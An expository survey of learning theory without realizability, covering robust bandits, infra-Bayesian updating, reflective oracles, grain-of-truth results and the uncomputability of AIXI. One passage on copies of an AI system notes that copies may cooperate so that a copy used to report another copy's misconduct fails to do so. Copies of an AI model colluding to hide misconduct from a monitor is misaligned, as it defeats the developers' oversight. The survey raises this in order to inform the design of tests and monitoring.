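When the data come from $\mu$, the ratio $M/\mu$ has an expected value of at most 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the truth starts with a weight of 1/1000, there is therefore at most a 1% chance that its weight ever falls to 1/100,000. This bound doesn't apply to false hypotheses. In the coin example, one of the two hypotheses had a weight of about $2\times10^{-48}$ after 10,000 flips.

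If the true environment is outside the class, every environment the agent ever samples will be false. Its actions may still turn out well if one of those environments resembles the real one in the ways that matter for the decision, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

### Competing with the best strategy in a class

When the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, learning theorists usually change the benchmark. An *agnostic guarantee* assumes nothing about the environment and limits how much worse the learner can do than the best strategy in a stated class. The log-loss bound is one example, and an ordinary test on fresh data is another. If a finished network gets 5% of 10,000 random test questions wrong, its error rate on further questions from the same source is very likely close to 5%, whatever the truth about the world.

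Learning guarantees are weaker in the agnostic setting, where no hypothesis is assumed to be correct, than in the realizable setting, where one is. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each answer a yes-or-no question every day for 10,000 days. If one of them is always right, a learner can follow the majority of those who have never been wrong. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining forecasters, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. If no forecaster is perfect, the learner cannot discard anyone for a single error. The standard method instead reduces a forecaster's weight after each error and follows one drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. With $N$ forecasters and $T$ days, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best forecaster by up to about $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, which is 186 in this example.

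Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that agnostic guarantees are hard to get beyond prediction of this kind. In supervised learning, where a learner sees examples with their correct labels, the obstacle is often computation. A computer can quickly find a plane that separates two kinds of points perfectly if one exists, but when none does, nobody knows a fast general method for finding the plane with the fewest errors.

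For agents, the obstacle is often the amount of data they need. Suppose a maze has 30 choices between left and right, and only one sequence of choices leads to a reward. There are more than a billion sequences, and each failed attempt rules out only one. A faster computer would not help, because the agent has to walk the maze to test a sequence. Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic reinforcement learning is usually intractable in the amount of data it needs.

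The same difficulty arises in *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and no choice affects which options come later. Agnostic regret in these problems grows with the square root of the number of competing strategies. With a million strategies and a million rounds, a bound of $\sqrt{10^6\cdot10^6}$ equals the number of rounds, so a learner could fail every time and still satisfy it. Agnostic guarantees therefore remove the realizability assumption completely, but for action they do so only where the class of strategies is small or has a helpful structure.

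### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a different approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, in 2020. It keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but lets hypotheses be incomplete. Suppose every second flip of a coin is heads, while the flips in between follow a process too complicated for the learner to model. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to every flip, so all the learner's ordinary hypotheses are false. But "every second flip is heads" is true, and a learner who discovers it can make money betting on those flips without being able to predict the others.

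Mathematically, a partial hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. The learner judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this value is highest. It does not assign probabilities to the distributions themselves.

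In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that makes the worst-case rule look reasonable. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", for the same prize. No single probability distribution justifies both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule justifies both because it compares the lowest possible probability of winning each bet, which is 1/3 for red and zero for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

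Learning requires a new rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a player wins \$1 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, she is told so and can win \$1 by correctly guessing whether it is red or black. Before the draw, her best plan is to guess black, because she then wins if the ball is yellow or black, which has probability 2/3. But if she hears "not yellow" and conditions every distribution in her set on it, the worst-case probability is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so she abandons her plan and guesses red.

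*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this. For each distribution, the update keeps the expected reward from the branches the news has ruled out and adds it to the value of every remaining choice. If black has probability $\theta$, yellow has probability $2/3-\theta$, which is also the expected reward from yellow. Guessing black is then worth $\theta+(2/3-\theta)=2/3$ for every $\theta$. Guessing red is worth $1/3+(2/3-\theta)$, which falls to $1/3$ in the worst case, when $\theta=2/3$. So she guesses black, as planned. When the set contains only one distribution, the update is the same as Bayes's rule.

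The worst-case rule would also have protected the learner in the coin example. If the learner's hypothesis is that the probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4 and may differ from flip to flip, it refuses the bet that wins \$1 or loses \$2. But it also refuses a bet on heads that wins \$2 or loses \$1, because that bet loses \$0.25 on average if the probability is 1/4, although it gains \$0.50 on average with the fair coin.

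### The robust bandit game

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) applied partial hypotheses to bandit problems, and the result is now called the robust bandit game. Kosoy and Pathak define it with an adversary who represents everything a hypothesis leaves unspecified. The adversary first picks a true hypothesis $h^*$ from a class $H$ that the learner knows. This hypothesis assigns a credal set $h^*(x)$ to each arm $x$. Each of the $T$ rounds then goes as follows:

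1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution $P_t$ in $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from $P_t$.
4. The learner gets the reward $r(x_t,y_t)$.

An arm's value is the expected reward it guarantees, and regret compares the learner with the best guaranteed value:

$$v^*(x)=\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],\qquad V^*=\max_x v^*(x),\qquad R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

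The learner thus competes with someone who knows the true partial hypothesis but does not know what the adversary will do. Kosoy had already shown that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible for a large family of these games, but her result did not bound the computing time.

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for a linear case, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome a point in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations $Cy+Bx+d=0$ that the average outcome $y$ of arm $x$ must satisfy. For example, the equations might fix the total delay on a route but not how it divides between the route's two legs. A technical condition prevents the solutions from just grazing the edge of the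 outcome ball. The learner's regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. No learner can do better than this square-root growth, because the same limit was already proved for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

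The algorithm keeps a record of the average outcomes it has seen. It scores each arm by its worst outcome but gives less weight to outcomes unlike those in the record, which makes it optimistic about arms it has little information about. It plays the best-scoring arm until the average outcome differs clearly from the record, then adds that average and chooses again. Each revision at least doubles a measure of the record's size, so there can be at most about $\log T$ revisions. If $\lambda$ is the size of the adjustment for unfamiliar outcomes, the total regret is roughly $\lambda\log T+T/\lambda$, and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt T$ balances the two terms.

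The learner never has to find out which hypothesis is true. If the adversary never uses some of the outcomes that $h^*$ allows, the learner will not discover that they were possible, but it loses nothing as a result.

The fast learner depends on the details of the linear case. If the outcomes form a simplex (the set of lists of a given length whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard. A fast learner for it would then also give fast methods for a large family of famous problems, and most computer scientists think no such methods exist. It also becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces and corners, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning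 is still hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so a practical method might still work well on most others, but the theorem cannot be extended to these cases in full. The positive result is also new. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their regret bound from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$ and that they used language models to draft the appendix proofs, so independent checking is especially valuable.

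### What a worst-case guarantee is worth

An agent can have low regret in the robust bandit game and still do poorly. Aryal and colleagues consider two arms that each pay \$1 or nothing. The chance of a payment is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and it may change in every round. The second arm has the better worst case, so $V^*=0.4$ and the robust agent always pulls it, however often the first arm would have paid. If the chances are in fact always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns about \$4,000 over 10,000 rounds when it could have earned \$7,000, yet its robust regret is zero.

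Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payments once the agent switches. The behaviour is right against such an adversary, but in a world that is complicated without being adversarial, the agent gives up \$3,000 to protect itself from a drop in payments that never happens.

They also built a test where caution can help. One arm pays \$1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents do not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing \$1,000. The robust agent considers both safe and risky worlds possible but assigns them no probabilities, while the Bayesian agents start with a stated probability that the world is risky. The table gives the median regret for the robust agent and for a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with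 the highest expected reward. Regret here is measured against the best policy for the actual world.

| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Bayesian agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the robust agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret is about 100 times as high as the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls, apparently out of 100. The agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap if the world were risky.

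The experiment shows how much a bad prior can worsen an agent's results when a single mistake is very harmful. It does not quite test the loss of realizability, because even the Bayesian with the wrong prior has the truth among its hypotheses, giving risky worlds a weight of 1%. It therefore leaves open how the robust agent would compare with a Bayesian if both lacked an accurate hypothesis. The problems are also tiny, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

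Robust learning also needs a form of realizability, because the true partial hypothesis $h^*$ must be in the class. This condition is much easier to meet, since a designer can always include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true. But that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so a guarantee based on it alone is useless. If the environment satisfies several hypotheses in the class, the regret bound holds for each of them, and the learner benefits from the one with the highest guaranteed value. A useful guarantee therefore requires the class to contain a hypothesis that is both true and informative.

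People often know facts of this kind about a complicated system. An engineer may be unable to predict what a program will do on a server but still know that it cannot write to the backup disk. A robust learner can use that fact without assuming anything else about the server. But if the program can write to the disk after all, and no weaker hypothesis in the class covers that case, the guarantee fails in the same way as an ordinary Bayesian one. The actions of an agent on a server also have lasting consequences, which bandit problems leave out. Appel and Kosoy have proved regret bounds for some problems with such consequences, but without an efficient algorithm.

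For prediction, theorists can drop the realizability assumption with little loss, since the learner matches the best hypothesis in its class instead of the truth. For action, they can drop it completely only when the class of competing strategies is small or simple. Otherwise, the best available results replace it with a weaker condition, but they use a pessimistic benchmark and, outside a few special cases, require an intractable computation.

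These results do not automatically apply to a trained network. Gradient descent does not run the robust bandit algorithm, and nobody can list a network's hypotheses to see whether a true and informative one is among them. This matters less for prediction, because anyone can compare the losses of a network and a rival predictor on the same text, but no comparable measurement exists for actions the network never tries.

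## Environments that contain agents as capable as the learner

A trained network operates among other learners, such as people, rival systems and often copies of itself. Realizability is unrealistic in this setting, and it can even be inconsistent, meaning that the agents' assumptions about one another cannot all be true.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's policy belongs to a class $\mathcal H$. Alice works out her best policy under this assumption. If that policy is not in $\mathcal H$, Bob is wrong about Alice because she reasoned well. Adding her policy to $\mathcal H$ may not help, because her best policy under the larger class may again fall outside it.

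### Two predictors in matching pennies

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins \$1 if the choices are the same, and Bob wins \$1 if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other either always plays heads or always plays tails, gives both hypotheses equal weight, and plays heads when undecided. Both play heads in the first round. Alice now expects Bob to always play heads, so she plays heads again. Bob expects the same of Alice, so he plays tails. After two rounds Alice has seen Bob play both sides, which neither of her hypotheses allows.

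A richer class of hypotheses cannot make both players' predictions correct. Alice wins when the two moves match, so if she is sure what Bob will play, she plays the same and wins exactly when her prediction is correct. Bob wins when the moves differ, so if he is sure what Alice will play, he plays the opposite and also wins exactly when he is correct. Since only one of them wins each round, exactly one prediction is wrong.

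*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that know each other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes, even with unlimited computing power.

Classical game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomize. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. Each can then predict the other's policy correctly. But the theory treats players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world, whereas an agent like AIXI has to learn about Bob the same way it learns about the weather. The theory also does not explain why a player who is indifferent between heads and tails should choose heads exactly half the time.

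### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium if each best-responds to beliefs that give the others' actual policies some positive weight, however small. They called this weight a *grain of truth*. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best policies of Bayesian agents who assume the other players' policies belong to that class.

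Some small classes of policies contain the best response to an opponent from the same class. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Consider the policies that cooperate until some step $t$, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The class of all policies can't be used either, because it is uncountable and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of its members.

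Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the difficulty is widespread. In many repeated games, if players optimize against sufficiently diverse beliefs, each chooses a policy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) generalizes this result. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it as a conflict between four conditions on a class of policies:

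- *Learnability*: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- *Purity*: for every policy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- *Consistency*: each agent has a nearly best response within the class.

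Matching pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose Alice, who wins when the moves match, has a best response in the class. By purity, the class also has a deterministic policy that only makes moves her best response might make, so it is just as good given her beliefs. By symmetry, Bob may be using the policy that works out this deterministic policy's next move and plays the opposite, so Alice would lose every round. But by learnability she would come to predict Bob's moves and could do better by matching them, so the deterministic policy was not a best response after all.

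Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found a different obstacle, which arises when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose Alice earns \$1.01 for matching Bob on heads and \$1 for matching him on tails. She is indifferent only if Bob plays heads with probability $1/2.01$ (about 49.75%). Bob does not know her payoffs, so he has no reason to choose exactly that probability. If he chooses any other, she has a single best move, which he can learn to exploit, and his change of behaviour then makes her predictions wrong. Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

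These results do not rule out every kind of rational learning. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies to Nachbar that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in a diverse class. This weaker requirement is consistent in many games, including coordination games, where players want to make matching choices. Matching pennies is difficult because each player gains from being unpredictable.

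### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle. A program can ask whether a machine $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle's answer $O(M,p)$ follows this rule:

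$$O(M,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Pr(M=1)>p,\\ 0 & \text{if }\Pr(M=1)<p,\\ \text{0 or 1, possibly at random} & \text{if }\Pr(M=1)=p.\end{cases}$$

The last line prevents a paradox. Let $M$ be a machine that queries the oracle on whether $M$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite answer. If the oracle always answered 1, $M$ would always output 0, and the oracle would be wrong. It would also be wrong if it always answered 0. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

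The harder step is to show that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently. Any guess about how often the oracle answers 1 to each question determines how every machine behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers would have been correct. A guess is a reflective oracle if its answers are correct for the behaviour it produces.

For the machine above, let $q$ be the guessed probability that the answer is 1. The corrected value is 1 when $q<1/2$, 0 when $q>1/2$, and can be anything from 0 to 1 when $q=1/2$. A graph of the corrected value against $q$ therefore has a vertical line at $q=1/2$. This line crosses the diagonal at 1/2, so a guess of 1/2 can match its correction. Without random answers, the graph would have a gap there instead, and no guess would match its correction. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem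 to prove that a match still exists with infinitely many questions.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\Pr(E=1)=\frac{u(\text{heads})-u(\text{tails})+1}{2},$$

where $u$ is the expected reward of each action, between 0 and 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The agent asks the oracle about $E$ with $p=1/2$ and plays heads if the answer is 1.

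In matching pennies, let $x$ be the probability that Alice plays heads and $y$ the probability that Bob does. Heads is worth $y$ to Alice and tails is worth $1-y$, so her machine outputs 1 with probability $y$. Bob's outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would make Bob play tails every time, so $y$ would be 0. Alice would then also play tails every time, making $x$ equal to 0, a contradiction. A similar contradiction arises if $x$ is below 1/2, so $x=1/2$. And $y$ must also be 1/2, because otherwise Alice would get a definite answer and $x$ would be 0 or 1. Neither player set out to randomize, and all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers.

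Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play. If two friends want to meet at either the station or the market, there is one equilibrium in which both go to the station and another in which both go to the market. They meet because they use the same oracle, and with different oracles they might wait in different places.

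### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a probabilistic program can simulate with access to one fixed reflective oracle, including all computable environments. If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or the other. A program with access to the oracle can compute a Bayesian agent's weighted average over the class. It can also compute the agent's best policy, because it can query the oracle to find which action has the higher expected reward. One such agent can therefore be part of another's environment, and each agent's hypotheses include the true one about the other.

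Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because the class violates purity. For example, it contains a policy that at step $t$ queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program on the list disagrees with it at some step. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it requires payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, while the class contains only countably many environments. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle has enough influence over programs that never halt to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The solution therefore depends on an exact equality that a reasoner with rounding errors would have trouble reproducing.

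Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents can fail to reach an equilibrium when they do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Alice wins a round if her choice matches Bob's, and Bob wins if it doesn't. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Bob always plays heads, so Alice wins two rounds in three. Alice would win every round by always playing heads, and Bob would win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, like the one that can stop AIXI from exploring, so neither changes its policy.

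Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it makes the agent try policies that are best in other environments it considers possible. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it over their class, the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1 for any $\varepsilon>0$. This holds in every computable environment with several agents, even if they are initially unaware of one another. The agents may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they never get to learn about them.

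Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later filled gaps in this work. For known repeated games, they construct a policy in the class that, for each policy $\pi$ in the class, gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\pi$ gives it. An agent that models its opponents by this policy has a grain of truth about all of them. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so Bayesian players come close to a Nash equilibrium without added exploration. The 2016 article stated this result without a full proof and required every player to know that the others are Bayesian, which turned out to be unnecessary.

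### Agents that predict themselves

The same mathematics allows an agent to be uncertain about its own future behaviour. AIXI searches through all its possible plans. *Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions and picks the best next action given that prediction. Similarly, a chess player might choose a move because she likes the resulting position and trusts herself to play it well.

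Self-AIXI requires a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its actual policy must be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a policy class that satisfies it. Wyeth and colleagues show that policies with access to a reflective oracle form such a class. The argument that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI also requires a technical condition on its behaviour in situations it does not reach. Nobody has yet shown that this condition holds for any pair of policy and environment classes.

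*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group mainly at Google, replaces environments with *universes*, which are hypotheses about everything, including the agent's own actions. What the agent does can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The Solomonoff prior favors such inferences because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

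Consider a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI system. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let $a$ be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one cooperates, and $b$ the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: }3a,\qquad \text{defect: }4b+(1-b)=1+3b.$$

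A classical agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so $a=b$ and defecting is always better by 1. For perfect copies in the same situation, $a=1$ and $b=0$, so cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's cooperates if $a-b$ is more than 1/3. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, since cooperating does not cause the other copy to cooperate. The Google group sides with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it.

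The group proves that its agents, given a grain of truth, converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each policy is nearly a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Experience may never correct a false estimate of $b$ if two agents always cooperate, because neither observes what the other would do after a defection. The group also defines an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but the convergence guarantee is for the subjective version.

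### What the solution costs

These results show that several learners can each include the truth about the others among their hypotheses, which the impossibility results had made doubtful. But the agents need unlimited computation. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it never indicates how close a guess is. Wyeth and Hutter regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent approach to agents inside their environments, but call its unbounded computation a serious limitation.

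The agents must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of one culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that uses the oracle only to predict itself, since it can use the same one throughout.

Kosoy and Pathak know of this work but still consider the problem open in its general and natural form. They point out that realizability requires the agent to be more expressive than its environment, and that realizability fails when Alice and Bob run similar source code or when Bob can predict Alice. They propose robust bandits instead, because a true partial description of Bob may be enough for Alice to do well.

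A reflective oracle gives correct answers about every program that uses it, including how those programs respond to its answers. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's forecasts of its own copies are correct in this way, even though the copies seem to be the best candidates for a shared oracle because they have the same parameters. If the forecasts are wrong, all the copies may make the same mistake.

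Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are given the same instructions, to choose the less crowded of two equally fast servers. If they choose deterministically, they all pick the same server, and any shared forecast of which server will be less crowded is false. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, which can help. If each copy chooses either server with probability 1/2, the number on each server will typically be within about 16 of 500. But if the network picks the first server 70% of the time, about 700 copies will go there. A reflective oracle would set the probability so that neither server was the better choice, while sampling only uses whatever probability training produced.

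The argument for cooperation between copies requires their choices to depend on each other, and frequent agreement alone does not establish this. If two copies each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other, they make the same choice in 82% of rounds. Yet $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, so one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's. Experimenters can measure the dependence, for example by changing one copy's instructions and not the other's. Cooperation between copies can also be bad for others. In the original story, the two prisoners cooperate by staying silent, and the prosecutor loses the case. Similarly, a developer who uses one copy of a model to report another copy's misconduct could miss the misconduct if the copies cooperate.

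A preference for the first server does no harm when one copy acts alone and becomes visible only when many copies choose at once, so testing a single copy will not settle these questions. Until theorists can drop the assumptions of a shared oracle and unlimited computation, a claim about how copies of a network behave together needs evidence from tests of the whole group.

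## Unbounded and uncomputable reasoning

AIXI and agents with a reflective oracle both need unlimited computation. Three gaps separate such agents from a trained network. No program carries out the ideal reasoning, so theorists first have to replace it with something computable. The replacement may need more steps than any computer could perform, so they then have to make it feasible. Even if a feasible program exists, gradient descent may not find it.

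### Degrees of uncomputability

A program can approach some quantities that it cannot compute. A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can print rising lower bounds that converge to it, even if it never shows how close they are. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which is a weaker property because the program's guesses may move up or down as they converge.

Whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable. An algorithm can output "no", run the program, and change its output to "yes" if the program halts. The output changes at most once and is eventually correct, but someone who sees "no" can never be sure that it is final.

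*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the Solomonoff prior on this scale. The prior probability of a string, $M(x)$, is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ when a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ prints $x$. If programs of 10, 12 and 15 bits have done so, $M(x)$ is at least 0.00125. But predicting the next symbol requires the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both terms keep rising, so the estimated ratio can go up or down, and the ratio is only limit computable.

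An adversarial sequence shows why no program computes $M$ exactly. If one did, a second program could run it and always print whichever of 0 and 1 had the lower probability under $M$. After $t$ symbols, $M$ would give the sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But if the second program is 1,000 bits long, $M$ must give its output a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. These bounds contradict each other after 1,001 symbols.

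The same construction produces an adversarial sequence for any trained network that reads the sequence so far and predicts the next bit. The network's log loss on that sequence is at least one bit for every symbol. A program that prints the sequence has to contain the network, so for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters the program is about 16 billion bits long. Solomonoff's predictor is therefore guaranteed to have a lower total loss than the network only after about 16 billion symbols. No increase in scale will produce a network that matches Solomonoff's predictor on every computable sequence, but ordinary data are not constructed adversarially.

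*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar argument to show that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, some computable environment could run AIXI and give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, then give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. Deviating would be worth at least the prior weight of this environment, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

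Exact optimality causes a further difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values may keep changing order forever, so a program that always picks the higher estimate never settles on one. A program that switches only when another action looks better by more than 0.01 eventually stays with an action close to the best, so near-optimal versions of AIXI are easier to approximate than AIXI itself.

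The definition of value also matters. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. An agent using it would choose a reward of 0.01 over a reward of 1 if the environment ended after the larger reward but continued, with no further reward, after the smaller one. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward received, which gives better behaviour in this example and makes the agent easier to compute.

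| Quantity | What a program can produce |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability of a string | Lower bounds that rise towards it |
| Solomonoff's probability of the next symbol | Guesses that converge |
| Near-optimal AIXI, counting every reward | Guesses that converge |
| Near-optimal AIXI, counting only endless futures | For some universal machines, not even converging guesses |

Their upper bound puts exact AIXI, with every reward counted, at most one level above limit computable, but their lower bound leaves open whether AIXI needs that level. Leike also describes a limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI and whose value approaches the optimum on average over time.

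Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. The requirement is reasonable but weak. A limit-computable agent has an *anytime algorithm*, which someone can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer, but there is no way to tell whether that answer is nearly right or whether much more computation would reverse it.

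### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory also assumes unlimited computation, in a less obvious way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from everything, including $1+1=2$. The laws of probability require that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the claim as of $1+1=2$, without calculating anything.

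This property is called *logical omniscience*. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so by this standard every reasoner with finite time is irrational.

A natural compromise is to respect only the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" from the start, and to apply Bayes's rule whenever someone proves a theorem. Unfortunately, this can make beliefs swing back and forth forever. Suppose a reasoner gives a conjecture $C$ a probability of 1/2. A colleague computes a distant digit of $\pi$, finds that it is even, and reports only the theorem "if $C$ is true, this digit is even". The theorem is valid, because its second half is true in any case. The reasoner had thought the digit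 equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the truth about $C$. The report rules out the case in which $C$ is true and the digit is odd, so the probability of $C$ falls to

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/2}=\frac13.$$

Each report of this kind halves the odds of $C$. Ten of them lower the odds to 1 to 1,024. The colleague can then switch to theorems of the form "if $C$ is false, this digit is even", each of which doubles the odds, and twenty of these raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. The colleague can keep moving the odds down and up in this way indefinitely while reporting only true theorems.

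Abram Demski proved a general result of this kind in 2016. The reasoner's mistake is to update on each theorem without considering how the colleague chose it. Sam Eisenstat later constructed a prior that avoids the problem, so not every way of updating on proofs is affected.

### Prices instead of coherent beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the Dutch book standard with one that a program can meet. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true. A price of 30 cents on day $n$ means the reasoner gives $\phi$ a probability of 30% that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems as the days pass. For example, on day $n$ it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

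A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling. Let $T_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares in $\phi$ that it buys on day $i$, with sales counted as negative, and let $P_i(\phi)$ be the price. A *world* $W$ assigns each sentence 1 for true or 0 for false. After $n$ days, the trader's total gain in world $W$ is

$$G_n(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\phi}T_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

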